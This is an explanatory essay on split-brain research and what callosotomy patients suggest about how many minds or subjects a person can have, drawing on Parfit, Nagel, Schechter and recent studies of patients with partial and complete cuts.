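# When a divided mind becomes two: hemispheres that fall out of step and are later rejoined

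## What the question asks, and what joins the two hemispheres

The two hemispheres of the human brain constantly exchange signals, mostly through a thick band of nerve fibres called the corpus callosum. In the twentieth century, surgeons began cutting this band in a small number of people with severe epilepsy to keep seizures from spreading, an operation called a callosotomy. Afterwards the patients seemed much the same in everyday life, but in laboratory tests one hemisphere often acted on information that the other showed no sign of having.

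These tests reopened an old dispute about whether a mind can have parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) recounts an argument René Descartes made in 1641. He wrote that he could distinguish no parts in himself as a thinking thing, and since anything material has parts, he concluded that the mind is not material. If surgery can divide a mind, his first premise is false. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* that the split-brain cases drew him into philosophy. They raise the question of when, if ever, one subject of experience becomes two, and whether two subjects can become one again if the signals between the hemispheres return.

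In an invented case, Anna sits at a table with her gaze fixed on a mark on the wall. At nine in the morning, something stops all signals between her hemispheres without harming either. A screen to the right of the mark shows a message from her brother, and a window to the left shows a dog digging up her bulbs. Because nerves carry each side of the visual field to the opposite hemisphere, only her left hemisphere takes in the message and only her right takes in the dog. If her eyes wandered, both halves would soon see nearly everything. By eleven, one half of her brain holds her brother's news and an intention to phone him, and the other holds annoyance about the bulbs and an intention to go outside. At noon the signals resume, and Anna gets up remembering both the message and the dog.

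The loss of signals at nine is separation, the growing difference over the next three hours is divergence, and the return of signals at noon is reunion. Each can happen without the next. Two halves that lost contact but kept receiving the same sights and thinking the same thoughts would be separate without diverging. Reunion means only that signals flow again, which isn't enough by itself to make the halves one mind, since two people on the telephone also exchange signals.

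People ask at least three different questions about such a case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* warns that many discussions leave it unclear which one is at stake. The first is how many subjects there were at a single moment, eleven o'clock. The second is which later subject is the same one as an earlier subject: whether either half at eleven was the Anna who had breakfast at eight, and whether the Anna who has lunch at one is the same being as either half. The third is whether sameness is what anyone should care about. In the encyclopedia's example, surgeons will put your brain into my head, and the resulting person will be in terrible pain unless one of us pays a large sum beforehand. If we are both entirely selfish, who has a reason to pay? Parfit and some others think you have a reason because the person will inherit your memories, aims and character,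 whether or not he is strictly you.

These questions are largely independent. Someone could hold that there were two subjects at eleven, that neither was the same person as Anna at breakfast, and that nothing bad had happened to anybody. The questions don't concern the loose sense in which people say that a friend came back from a war "a different person", which describes a change in one person who has existed throughout. Conflicting desires aren't enough to make two subjects either, since one person can want both cake and a smaller waist.

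### The Ship of Theseus

Philosophers have a much older puzzle about gradual change. According to Plutarch's *Theseus* (1914 translation), the Athenians kept the thirty-oared galley on which Theseus had sailed to Crete and back, occasionally replacing its old timbers with sound ones. The ship lasted until the time of Demetrius Phalereus, who governed Athens from 317 to 307 BC. It became a stock example for philosophers, who disagreed about whether it remained the same ship.

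Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder in 1655, in a passage reproduced in Pomona College's course notes. Suppose a man had kept the old planks as they were removed and later put them back together in the same order, so that there were two ships. If a ship's identity lies in its form, the arrangement that lasts while the matter changes, then both are the original ship. Hobbes thought this absurd, because two things would be one thing. Matter also fails as a general rule for identity, because a human body's matter changes constantly, and the man who is punished would never be the man who sinned.

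Hobbes thought the answer depends on the name used in asking the question. A river is the same river as long as it flows from the same spring, even though its water changes. He took "ship" to mean matter in a certain shape, so a ship with none of its original planks is a different ship, and one halfway through its repairs is partly the same and partly different. Parfit (1984), by contrast, says in *Reasons and Persons* that a wooden ship whose original wood has all been replaced over fifty years in harbour is still the same ship, because its physical history is continuous.

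Anna's hemispheres resemble the ship in two ways. A surgeon could in principle cut the callosum one fibre at a time, and it seems that no single cut would turn one mind into two. After the separation, each half could plausibly be called the continuation of the earlier Anna, much as each ship could plausibly be called Theseus's.

Beyond that, the comparison is weaker. Everybody in Hobbes's story agrees that there are two ships and disputes only which is the old one, whereas in Anna's case the number itself is in dispute. The ship's planks are replaced, but Anna's brain has more or less the same cells at noon as at nine. The changes are in which parts can signal to which, and in what each part has seen, remembered and decided. The most important difference is that a ship has no point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that there is no determinate answer about the ships,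 and that an insurance adjuster and a history buff may reasonably give different ones. Many philosophers, including Bishop Joseph Butler in 1736, have insisted that persons cannot be like that. Their view is appealing because whether somebody who is watching the dog is also reading the message at that moment does not seem to depend on who is asking or why.

Parfit's example of a gold watch is closer to reunion than the ship is. The watch lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month before the repairer puts it back together. On one view it does not exist during that month, and on another it exists in pieces. Unlike the parts of the watch, which do nothing on the shelf, Anna's halves go on seeing and wanting things during the three hours they are apart, and an account of her reunion has to explain what becomes of those experiences and desires.

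### The connections and the crossed wiring

Cutting the corpus callosum alone would not do to Anna what the story requires, although it is the largest link between the hemispheres. StatPearls' *Neuroanatomy, Corpus Callosum* puts the number of fibres at about 200 million, and Lancaster University's *Corpus callosum* gives an estimate of 250 million, in a cross-section of about 6.2 square centimetres. Many of these fibres connect one patch of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, to the matching patch on the other side.

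Other routes also connect the hemispheres. The callosum is one of five commissures, bundles that cross the midline at the level where they start. De Souza, in *Corpus Callosum*, lists the rest as the anterior, posterior, hippocampal and habenular commissures. Other fibres cross from one level to another. Below the cortex, the two hemispheres also share a brainstem, the stalk that leads down to the spinal cord. Near its top, the superior colliculus receives visual information from both hemispheres and sends information to both, as de Haan, Corballis and colleagues point out in their 2020 review, *Split-Brain*. Some surgeons cut only the callosum and others also cut smaller commissures, but all leave the structures below the cortex intact. So no callosotomy patient has two wholly isolated hemispheres, and much of the argument about these patients concerns how much information the surviving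 routes carry.

The wiring between the brain and the rest of the body is largely crossed. Each eye takes in both sides of the scene, but the nerves sort the signals so that whatever lies to the right of the point of gaze goes first to the left hemisphere, and whatever lies to the left goes first to the right hemisphere. The left hemisphere also receives touch signals from the right hand and directs its fine movements, and the right hemisphere does the same for the left hand. The hemispheres differ in speech, which the left one controls in most people.

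None of this is noticeable in an ordinary brain, because the connecting tracts give each hemisphere access to what the other has received. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) explains that after the surgery, information more or less stays in the hemisphere where it first arrived. The usual example is the word TAXABLE, placed so that TAX falls to the left of the point of gaze and ABLE to the right. Most people read the whole word, but a callosotomy patient will typically say "able" and write "tax" with the left hand.

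The crossing is not complete everywhere. Both hemispheres have some control over the upper part of each arm, and de Haan and colleagues think it is still unsettled how much the hemisphere on the same side contributes. This makes it harder for experimenters to infer from the responding hand which hemisphere chose the response.

### Subjects, streams, and two kinds of unity

The question "One mind or two?" is too blunt for these patients, and philosophers have developed more precise terms. One is phenomenal unity, the relation between two experiences when there is something it is like to have them together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a driver named Mary feels a warm steering wheel while hearing "Goodnight Irene" on the radio. There is something it is like for her to feel the wheel, something it is like to hear the song, and something it is like to have both experiences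 together. If Mary felt the wheel and a driver in the next car heard the song, both experiences would occur but nobody would have them together.

In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) distinguish this from access unity, which concerns how a mind can use its contents, not how they feel. Two contents have access unity when both are available to the same reasoning, report and action. Someone who sees a book on the windowsill and hears rain starting can mention both, work out that the book will get wet, and move it. Experimenters observe what a patient says, writes or picks up, which is always a matter of access. A patient who cannot put TAX together with ABLE has lost some access unity, but it takes a further argument to conclude that the patient's experiences are no longer unified either.

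A stream of consciousness is a series of experiences. Someone has the experiences of each moment together, and they follow on from those of the moment before. For example, someone listening to a tune hears a melody spread out in time. If she merely remembered the first four notes while the fifth was sounding, she ought to hear a chord instead.

"Subject" is the hardest of these words. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole* Number, use a deliberately narrow definition, on which a subject is a maximal bundle of experiences with phenomenal unity. Start with one experience, add everything that goes together with it and with the rest, and stop when there is nothing left to add. Their Marcel sips tea with madeleine crumbs in it, and feels the warmth, tastes the cake and remembers his days in Combray all at once. That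 is one subject. An experience that went together with no other would be a subject by itself. (They doubt that experiences always bundle so neatly, and argue that the number of subjects need not be a definite whole number.)

The remaining terms describe relations between a person at one time and a person at another. Parfit defines psychological connectedness as the holding of direct links, such as remembering yesterday's lunch or doing this afternoon what one decided to do this morning. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit counts it as strong when the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of fifty may remember very little of being thirty, and so have few direct links to that time, but she is still continuous with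 her younger self because each day in between is strongly connected to the next. Parfit needs the chains because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C) and strong connectedness is not.

In these terms, each half at eleven is strongly connected to the Anna of breakfast time, provided that both halves carry her older memories and habits. Neither half remembers what the other saw at ten. At one o'clock Anna has direct links to both halves.

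Even given this description, the number of subjects at eleven depends partly on the definition of "subject". On the narrow definition, there were two if no experience in one half went together with any experience in the other. Wider definitions bring in memory, character, unconscious processes or the body, and can give a different number for the same facts. Bayne, for instance, has used "subject" in a biological sense, and Anna looks like one animal. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Unity of Consciousness* remark that even the number of animals in a split brain is not obvious. Parfit imagines a patient facing a screen that is half red and half blue, who writes with one hand that he can see only red and with the other that he can see only blue. Parfit counts two streams of consciousness and one person. He adds that in a sense there are no persons, since he denies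 that a person is something separate from a brain, a body and a series of mental events.

The choice of definition also affects a claim that Bayne and Chalmers find plausible, that all of a subject's experiences at a given time must have phenomenal unity. *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) objects that the claim is too vague until someone defines "subject", and that every plausible definition makes it trivially true. The claim is plainly trivial under the narrow definition, at least, because an experience that does not go together with the others in a bundle belongs, by definition, to another subject. If "subject" means a living human body, the claim is no longer trivial, and a callosotomy patient might be a counterexample.

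## What callosotomy patients can and cannot do, and how little connection is enough

Surgeons in Rochester, New York, performed the first callosotomies for epilepsy in 1939, and even researchers who studied the patients at length found them little changed. As Rosen (2018) recounts in *One Brain. Two Minds?*, many people accepted this finding for two decades. The tests were flawed because they let the same information reach both hemispheres. In the 1960s Roger Sperry, a neuroscientist at Caltech, and his graduate student Michael Gazzaniga found a way to give information to one hemisphere at a time.

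### A classic trial, step by step

*Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* describes the experimental set-up. The patient keeps her gaze on a fixed point between two screens, which hide her hands. The experimenter flashes a picture on one screen for 100 milliseconds, too short a time for her to turn her eyes towards it, so only the opposite hemisphere receives it.

Suppose a picture of a spoon appears on the right side of a callosotomy patient's visual field. Her left hemisphere receives it, and she says "a spoon". Her right hand can also pick out a spoon from a group of objects. *Conscious unity, split perception* (2017) describes the textbook version of the result, in which her left hand gives no sign that she saw anything.

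Now the experimenter flashes the spoon on the left and asks what she saw. She says she saw nothing, but she can pick out the spoon with her left hand, though not with her right.

She can see on the left, because her left hand finds the correct object, and she knows the word, because she says it when the spoon appears on the right. She fails only when the picture reaches one hemisphere and the other controls the response, a pattern called disconnection syndrome. It also appears with touch. In Fernandez (2025), *New findings in split-brain science*, the psychologist Michael Miller explains that a patient with closed eyes can name a comb in her right hand but not in her left. If somebody tells her to use whatever is in her left hand, she runs it through her hair.

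Patients can be unable to explain what their left hand has done. De Haan and colleagues describe a recorded demonstration in which the word "Texas" appeared to the left of a patient called Joe, and his left hand drew a cowboy hat. What he said showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

Some results look as if the hemispheres had combined their information when they had not. Shown "arrow" on one side and "bow" on the other, a patient called JW drew a bow and arrow with his left hand. But Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) note in *Unifying control over the body* that when the words were "hot" and "dog", his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, never a hot dog. Apparently each hemisphere could steer the left hand well enough to add its own picture, and the two words were combined only on the paper. Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga (2000) write in *Cortical and Subcortical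 Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy* that the patient in these experiments drew far fewer combined pictures when he couldn't see the paper.

### What still gets across

Patients can do a good deal that the textbook pattern leaves out. According to de Haan and colleagues, every patient tested can detect a flash anywhere in the visual field and report where it was. (So patients who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they couldn't identify what they saw.) Most patients can't say whether two shapes on opposite sides match, but they can judge whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, and whether a dot seemed to jump from one side to the other.

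In a 1988 chapter, Gazzaniga held that only crude spatial information and processes of attention cross between the hemispheres without the callosum. In one of his experiments, which Funnell and colleagues describe, a patient with a complete cut could name a digit that only the right hemisphere had received, provided the patient knew which two digits were possible. The same patient could not match stimuli across the two sides.

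In a 1994 experiment that Volz and colleagues cite, callosotomy patients searched a display for a patterned target. They were roughly twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides as when all of it was on one side. People with an intact callosum got no such benefit. The obvious explanation is that the patients' hemispheres searched their own halves at the same time.

### Pinto's two patients and the cueing dispute

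Until recently, the evidence for the textbook pattern consisted largely of descriptions of what patients did, and nobody had measured how much it mattered which hand responded. In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) set out to measure this in two patients, DDC and DDV. Scans had confirmed that both had a complete cut, and both were at least ten years past surgery.

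The patients reported whether something had appeared and where, using the left hand, the right hand or speech. They detected things almost perfectly and located them well above chance, whichever way they responded. On the textbook account, the left hand should have done well for things on the left and badly for things on the right. In further tests, one patient could compare two pictures on the same side but not two on opposite sides. He was better at matching pictures on the left and better at naming them on the right, so the side still mattered a great deal. Which hand he used made no difference, even on trials where he rated himself confident, and the researchers took his confidence as a sign that he was conscious of what he reported.

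Neuroskeptic's *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?* quotes the researchers as adding that both patients said they saw the whole visual field, controlled the whole body, and felt as unified as before the operation. This is weak evidence, because if the patients answered in speech, the answers came from the hemisphere that talks. Pinto and colleagues conclude that each patient was a single perceiver whose two streams of visual information were never combined.

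Volz and Gazzaniga replied that the hemispheres could be cueing each other through behaviour. Suppose the right hemisphere receives a shape at the top left and the eyes drift that way. Because the hemispheres share the same eyes, the left can detect the drift and say "top left" without having received the shape. Pinto's team had checked the patients' gaze while the picture was on the screen, but Rosen notes that they did not check it while the patients were responding. Volz and colleagues add that the cues could be eye or face movements too small for an observer to notice, and that the patients had had many years to get good at using them.

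Pinto's team had considered cueing and thought it too slow and too crude. They assumed a cue could carry only the answer to one yes-or-no question, and they had stopped the patients' hands from touching. In a further test, patients responded to the colour of a circle about equally fast with either hand, although passing a cue should have taken extra time.

The one-bit limit that Pinto's team set on cueing looks too low. Volz and colleagues describe an earlier patient, LB, who could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, a choice among eight that requires three bits. He admitted that he counted silently until one number "stood out", and he took longer for larger numbers. Cueing of this kind should therefore affect response times. Pinto's team reported times for the colour task but not for the experiments with spoken answers. Times would have been most useful there, because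 a hemisphere's partial control over the hand on its own side cannot explain speech.

The two camps also describe the results differently. Volz and colleagues say the patient could report where things were across the divide but not what they were. They would expect this from cueing, since a glance can easily indicate a place but not an object's identity. Pinto's summary is that the patients also identified things well above chance, with every kind of response. If so, cueing is harder to defend as an explanation, unless there were few pictures to choose from. Michael Corballis and colleagues objected in 2018 that both camps had paid too little attention to the intact pathways through the midbrain. Cueing, midbrain pathways and same-side control of the hand could all contribute.

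To try to settle the matter, Miller has since given some newer callosotomy patients in Germany a computerised version of Pinto's task while tracking their eyes. He reports in an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026) that he found no indication of unified control. De Haan, who worked with Pinto, defended the original findings at the same session. However, he now writes that the cut does "not necessarily" create two agents, whereas the claim in the 2017 paper was that it does not.

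Miller's result is evidence for cueing, but I wouldn't treat the question as settled, because his patients had their operations in the last few years and Pinto's had theirs long before.

The tracking may have removed a cue, or the newer patients may not yet have developed other ways of sharing information. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*, raises the possibility that the split is real but temporary. If so, the hemispheres of Pinto's patients partly reunited over the years without the callosal fibres growing back.

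### Three complete cuts and one centimetre of splenium

In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested four patients from the same German group. Three of them (NR, TJ and LJ) had a complete callosotomy. The fourth, BT*, kept about one centimetre of the splenium, the rearmost part of the callosum. According to Miller, the surgeon had intended to cut all of it but stopped because an artery was becoming congested. All four patients kept their anterior, posterior and hippocampal commissures.

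Anatomists have long held that different parts of the callosum carry different kinds of information, with vision crossing in the splenium and touch further forward. On that view, BT* should have passed the visual tests and failed the others.

Most of the tasks compared two kinds of trial. In an uncrossed trial, the same hemisphere receives the information and controls the response. In a crossed trial, one hemisphere receives the information and the other has to respond. The researchers counted a patient as disconnected on a task if he or she beat chance on uncrossed trials but not on crossed ones. In the touch task, the experimenter lightly touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient then indicated that spot on the same hand (uncrossed) or the matching spot on the other hand (crossed). The researchers compared the two hands on block patterns, at which the right hemisphere is usually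 better, and on gestures, which depend on understanding speech.

| Task | Trial | BT* | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers are held up | uncrossed (right side) | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | – |
| | crossed (left side) | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | – |
| Same number of fingers on both sides? | crossed | 9/10 | 4/10 | – | 2/4 |
| Locate a touch | uncrossed | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| | crossed | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
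| Name an object by touch | uncrossed (right hand) | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| | crossed (left hand) | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |
| Copy a pattern with blocks | left hand | 8/8 | 8/8 | 5/6 | – |
| | right hand | 8/8 | 8/8 | 0/2 | – |
| Make a gesture on spoken command | right hand | 6/6 | 6/6 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| | left hand | 6/6 | 5/6 | 4/12 | 0/3 |

BT* showed no disconnection on any task. The other three patients all showed disconnection, but to different degrees. NR copied the patterns and made the gestures about equally well with either hand. His family said he regularly practised similar exercises, and he may also have had these abilities in both hemispheres before surgery.

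TJ is the clearest case. When the experimenter put an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing, and the team gave up after one trial. Yet she located all 26 touches when she could answer with the hand that had been touched, so her left hand had not lost its feeling. With the blocks, her right hand couldn't even form a two-by-two square, and she said something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then made most of the patterns quickly. It also copied all nine gestures by sight, after managing only four of twelve on spoken command.

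The tests used few trials, and they support some conclusions much better than others. Someone guessing among five fingers would get ten out of ten about once in ten million attempts, so BT* was certainly transferring information about touch. He also wore a blindfold, which rules out a stray glance. The evidence for the failures is weaker. LJ had only three crossed trials and would have needed a perfect score to beat chance. In naming objects by touch, NR was counted as failing with three out of five, and BT* as succeeding with four. The researchers put chance at one in five, but that is right only if the patient knows which five objects are in use. If NR didn't know, three correct names would suggest that some information was getting across.

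Several tests also ended early because patients were tired or frustrated, and the comparisons between hands for blocks and gestures did not reach statistical significance in any patient. The researchers did not preregister the study, meaning they published no plan before collecting the data. The prediction that BT* would fail most of the tests fairly reflects what the older anatomy implies, but they did not make it in advance. By their own account, they noticed his normal performance in early testing and only then found the explanation in his scan and the surgeon's report. The tests also cannot rule out every deficit, since they may be insensitive to whatever the front of the callosum does.

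### The same patients in the scanner

A companion study, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025), used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity, to measure how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the researchers compared six patients with 100 healthy adults. Four of the patients had a complete cut, one kept about 62 percent of the callosum, and BT* kept about 10 percent.

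After a complete cut, activity in the two hemispheres was far less coordinated, and networks that normally span both sides were largely confined to one. In both patients with partial cuts, activity looked much like that of the healthy adults. In BT*, this was true even of networks that the surviving fibres were not expected to serve. CRC 1451's *Project B06* (2025), a summary from the Cologne research centre involved in the work, concludes that the callosum's structure and function do not strictly correspond.

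Even ten percent of the callosum contains some 20 million fibres, if they are spread roughly evenly.

Two regions can show coordinated activity without exchanging signals, because both may be responding to the same thing. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, tested this by showing a film to eight patients, six of them with complete cuts. Coordination increased across many networks, even without direct connections between the hemispheres. Even at rest, some sensory and motor networks had looked joined in patients who failed the behavioural tests. So the scan of BT* would be weak evidence by itself. It is more persuasive alongside his test scores and the scans of patients with complete cuts, who showed much less coordination in the same scanner.

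### Time, or the amount of fibre?

Earlier patients with similar cuts did worse than BT*. Funnell and colleagues summarise a 1989 study by Gail Risse and others in which patients who kept only a third of the splenium could transfer visual information between the hemispheres but nothing else. Bekir and colleagues point out that Risse's team tested these patients within about six months of surgery. Another patient, JKN, also failed some tests, probably within a year of surgery. DB is harder to classify, because the original report describes her as disconnected in naming objects by touch, but she named 75 percent of them correctly with her left hand.

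BT* had his first assessment 70 months after surgery and the full set of tests at about 87 months. Bekir and colleagues therefore favour the explanation that his brain slowly reorganised over the years to send many kinds of information through the remaining fibres. Miller told Fernandez that the scans showed some "unusual routing" of networks from the front of the brain to the back, possibly to cross between the hemispheres there.

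They also suggest a threshold amount of fibre, below which the hemispheres stay disconnected and above which they work together normally. JKN may have kept less of his splenium than BT* did. The two ideas are compatible, since a brain might need a minimum amount of fibre to reorganise.

Time alone doesn't seem to restore the ability to compare things across the hemispheres when no callosal fibres remain. After at least ten years, Pinto's patient still couldn't compare pictures on opposite sides, whereas BT* compared finger counts correctly nine times out of ten. Bekir's team tested three patients with complete cuts, but only 6 to 34 months after surgery, which is too soon to show whether more time would help.

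The case of a woman whom Funnell and colleagues call patient 2 suggests that time and a few remaining fibres aren't always enough either. Five years after her supposedly complete callosotomy, a scan showed surviving fibres at both ends of the callosum. She still performed at chance when comparing colours, sizes or shapes across the two sides. Yet when "break" appeared on one side and "fast" on the other, she drew breakfast. She combined the words in every such trial. She could also judge with 77 percent accuracy whether two words rhymed if they looked and sounded alike, such as "look" and "book", but not if they only sounded alike.

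Her case favours the view that the amount or position of the fibre matters. It counts against a sharp threshold, because someone just below one should look like a patient with a complete cut, and she didn't. On present evidence, recovery probably takes both enough fibre and enough time, but the evidence for time comes from comparing a handful of people who also differed in how much fibre they had kept. Testing the same patient repeatedly from the first weeks onward would separate the effects of fibre and time. Miller suspects that most of the reorganisation happens within a year, and says his team has begun such studies.

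### From test scores to subjects

Even a sharp jump in test scores need not reflect a sharp change in the brain. To show with one hand which finger of the other was touched, a patient needs only enough information to pick one finger out of five. Any connection that delivers this in time will produce a score of ten out of ten, whether it contains a tenth of the callosum or all of it. As communication between the hemispheres gradually declined, the score could therefore stay perfect and then collapse over a narrow range. The studies of the German patients also included nobody with between zero and about 10 percent of the callosum intact, which is where the threshold would have to be.

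Bekir and colleagues use "functional unity" to mean the absence of a disconnection syndrome, so it is a form of access unity, not phenomenal unity. BT*'s results give the same behavioural grounds for counting one subject as anyone else's would. They don't show that a patient who fails the tests contains two subjects, since such a patient still shares some information between the hemispheres. The neuroscientist Christof Koch interprets the German results as showing one mind in BT* and two after a complete cut, but his interpretation relies partly on a theory of consciousness.

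The results count against the view that a mind becomes more divided in proportion to how much of the callosum a surgeon cuts. BT* lost about nine tenths of his and performed like someone who had lost none. He is an example of reunion only if his hemispheres were disconnected in the first months after surgery, when nobody tested him. In that case, they began working together again through the remaining centimetre of fibre.

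## How many minds a callosotomy patient has

Test scores can't settle how many subjects there are in a patient whose corpus callosum has been completely cut, and asking the patient doesn't help much either. William McDougall, a British psychologist, believed in something like a soul and expected consciousness to remain undivided after the cut. He asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his corpus callosum if he ever fell incurably ill, so that he could report the result (Schechter, 2018, *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*). The operation never took place, and a spoken report would have come only from the hemisphere that talks.

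### Nagel's five readings

The philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to settle by argument how many minds these patients have. In *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness* (1971), he set out five ways of describing the patients and rejected all of them.

The simplest answer is that the patient has one mind, in the left hemisphere, and that the right hemisphere is an automaton. Nagel thought the right hemisphere does too much to be an automaton. It follows spoken instructions, combines what it sees with what it feels, and can spell simple words with plastic letters. He argued that if someone lost the left hemisphere altogether, we wouldn't say that the person had become an automaton. The right hemisphere's inability to speak isn't a good reason to deny it consciousness either. The philosopher Tim Bayne points out that requiring speech would also exclude babies and people who have lost their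 language after a stroke.

Another possibility is that the right hemisphere has conscious experiences that belong to no mind. Nagel replied that these experiences are too well organised for that. The right hemisphere sees the picture, understands what the experimenter wants and moves the left hand to do it, which is about as much organisation as we require of a mind in any other case.

Perhaps the patient has two minds, one of which can talk. This fits the laboratory results easily. Nagel objected that outside the laboratory, patients deal with the world much as a single person does. He also worried that the same reasoning would imply that everybody has two minds, even without the surgery.

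Another possibility is that the patient has one mind with oddly dissociated contents, some from each hemisphere. Nagel thought we can't make sense of this as a single point of view. If you see two coloured patches at once, you can tell whether they match just by attending to them. The patient attends to both patches and responds correctly to each, but still can't say whether they match. Nagel couldn't imagine being a single subject in that condition.

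The remaining reading is that the patient normally has one mind, and has two only while an experiment is giving the hemispheres different inputs. He rejected that too, and concluded that no whole number of minds is correct, rather than that the correct number is unknowable. Our idea of a single mind assumes a degree of integration that these patients have in some respects and lack in others, so we can't use it to count their minds. He suspected that the unity of ordinary people is also just a matter of how well their parts work together.

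Two of his rejections depend on disputable assumptions. He ruled out one unusual mind because a single mind must be able to compare its experiences, and two minds because two minds in one body should be more noticeable in daily life. Most later accounts reject one of these assumptions.

### A second mind only while the inputs differ

The most interesting of the five readings for the question of timing is that experiments produce the second mind. On this reading, the surgery only makes a split possible. The split happens when the hemispheres receive different inputs, so its timing depends on when they diverge rather than when they were separated.

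A patient who had a complete callosotomy years ago may have one mind at breakfast, when she looks around freely and both hemispheres take in the same kitchen. She may have two minds later that morning, when she fixes her gaze on a mark in the laboratory and a spoon flashes up to the left of it. By lunchtime she may have one again. If so, reunion is common and easy, and it requires no new connection between the hemispheres.

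The view that patients have a second mind only during experiments is attractive because it takes both the laboratory results and the patients' ordinary conduct at face value. Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, lists the philosophers Charles Marks and Michael Tye among its later defenders. Nagel had two objections. First, the experiment makes no anatomical change in the patient. A picture appears for a tenth of a second, and it would be strange if that were enough to bring a mind into existence, particularly if the only reason for believing in the mind is that it helps to explain the results. Second, even during a trial the patient mostly acts as one person. She sits still, looks where she is told and follows the instructions. If she has two minds in the laboratory, they are cooperating on nearly everything, so they could also be cooperating in ordinary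 life.

Nagel's second objection seems stronger. The anatomy stays the same during an experiment, but the activity in the hemispheres changes, and a defender can say that the division is in the pattern of activity. Bayne thinks this reply is unpromising because demanding tasks don't split other people's consciousness. But other people have an intact callosum, so they aren't a very good guide to what a demanding task would do to someone without one.

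A more radical defence denies that the structure of experience depends only on the brain. In *Split-brain syndrome and extended perceptual consciousness*, Downey (2017) argues for a version of the experiments-only reading on which conscious perception partly depends on things outside the head. In ordinary life the patient's eye movements let both hemispheres see nearly everything, so on a view like this, these movements could be part of what holds her mind together. Experimenters remove this connection, which the surgery left intact, by making her keep her eyes still.

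Neither defence deals with what happens after the trial. Five minutes after seeing a spoon, the right hemisphere may still remember it while the left knows nothing about it, even though the patient is now free to look wherever she likes. If a difference in content is enough for two minds, the second mind can outlast the trial. Bayne makes a related point that even when both hemispheres see the same kitchen, their thoughts, moods and intentions would presumably differ. So a defender has to say how much difference it takes. If any difference is enough, the patient has two minds almost all the time, starting soon after surgery, and the view is hard to distinguish from the plain two-minds reading. If the difference must be large, the experiments don't suggest how large.

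### Two minds in one person

Schechter presents the problem as three claims that can't all be true: a callosotomy patient has two minds, a callosotomy patient is one person, and each person has exactly one mind. Most philosophers have rejected one of the first two. Schechter accepts both and rejects the third.

Schechter's case for two minds starts from trials like one she describes in a blog post about her book. The word KEY appears on the left and RING on the right. The patient says he saw "ring", but his left hand points to a picture of a key. When the experimenter lets him look at that picture and asks about the word on the left, he may work out that it was "key".

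What the right hemisphere saw has now led the left to a correct judgment, but only because the patient pointed and saw where the hand was pointing. A bystander watching the patient point could have reached the same conclusion. In *The Subject in Neuropsychology*, Schechter finds in the early research on these patients the idea that the hemispheres affect each other as two people do, through behaviour and sensation.

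Schechter argues that the route matters because we pick out kinds of mental state partly by what they directly cause. Perceptions cause beliefs. Beliefs can also cause perceptions, as when someone who believes her hairbrush is under the bed looks there and sees it, but nobody treats this as an exception to the rule because the belief acts through a bodily movement. After the surgery, what the right hemisphere perceives leads directly to judgments in the right hemisphere, but mostly reaches the left only indirectly, through bodily movement. The direct causation that makes up thinking therefore happens much more within each hemisphere than between them.

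Indirect influence alone doesn't show that there are two minds, since a person who writes a shopping list and reads it later also influences herself indirectly. Each half must also have enough in it to be a thinker by itself. Schechter therefore counts more than a hemisphere as part of each thinker. One, which she calls L, is the whole patient except for the right hemisphere, and the other, R, is the whole patient except for the left. They share the brainstem and nearly all of the body. Each resembles a person who has had one hemisphere removed, and such people can obviously think. L and R don't need different personalities to be two thinkers, since two thinkers could be exactly alike.

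She names five patients of whom she thinks this is true, including JW, who drew the bow and arrow, and LB, who counted silently to name numbers on his left. She is slightly less sure of one of the other three. She doubts that it is true of another patient, NG. According to Bayne, NG could match a pattern felt with her left hand to one she saw on the right, which requires information to cross between the hemispheres, but she couldn't match a pattern felt with her right hand to one on the left.

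### The shared brainstem, the shared body and daily life

The surgery leaves the lower brain whole. This region contributes to emotion, attention and the control of movement as well as carrying signals in and out, so some of the interaction between the hemispheres is direct. Schechter calls this the most difficult objection to her view. She grants that the two minds aren't fully separate, but argues that little passes between them directly and that most of the apparent unity has another source.

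Suppose R sees a funny picture and the patient laughs. Asked why, the patient says, "A funny picture, I guess." L can feel and hear the laugh and could have guessed the cause from that, as anyone else in the room would have from hearing it, so the answer doesn't show that both halves share one amusement. Schechter accepts that some emotional influence between them must be more direct than this, through hormones for instance, but she thinks the best-known examples don't require it.

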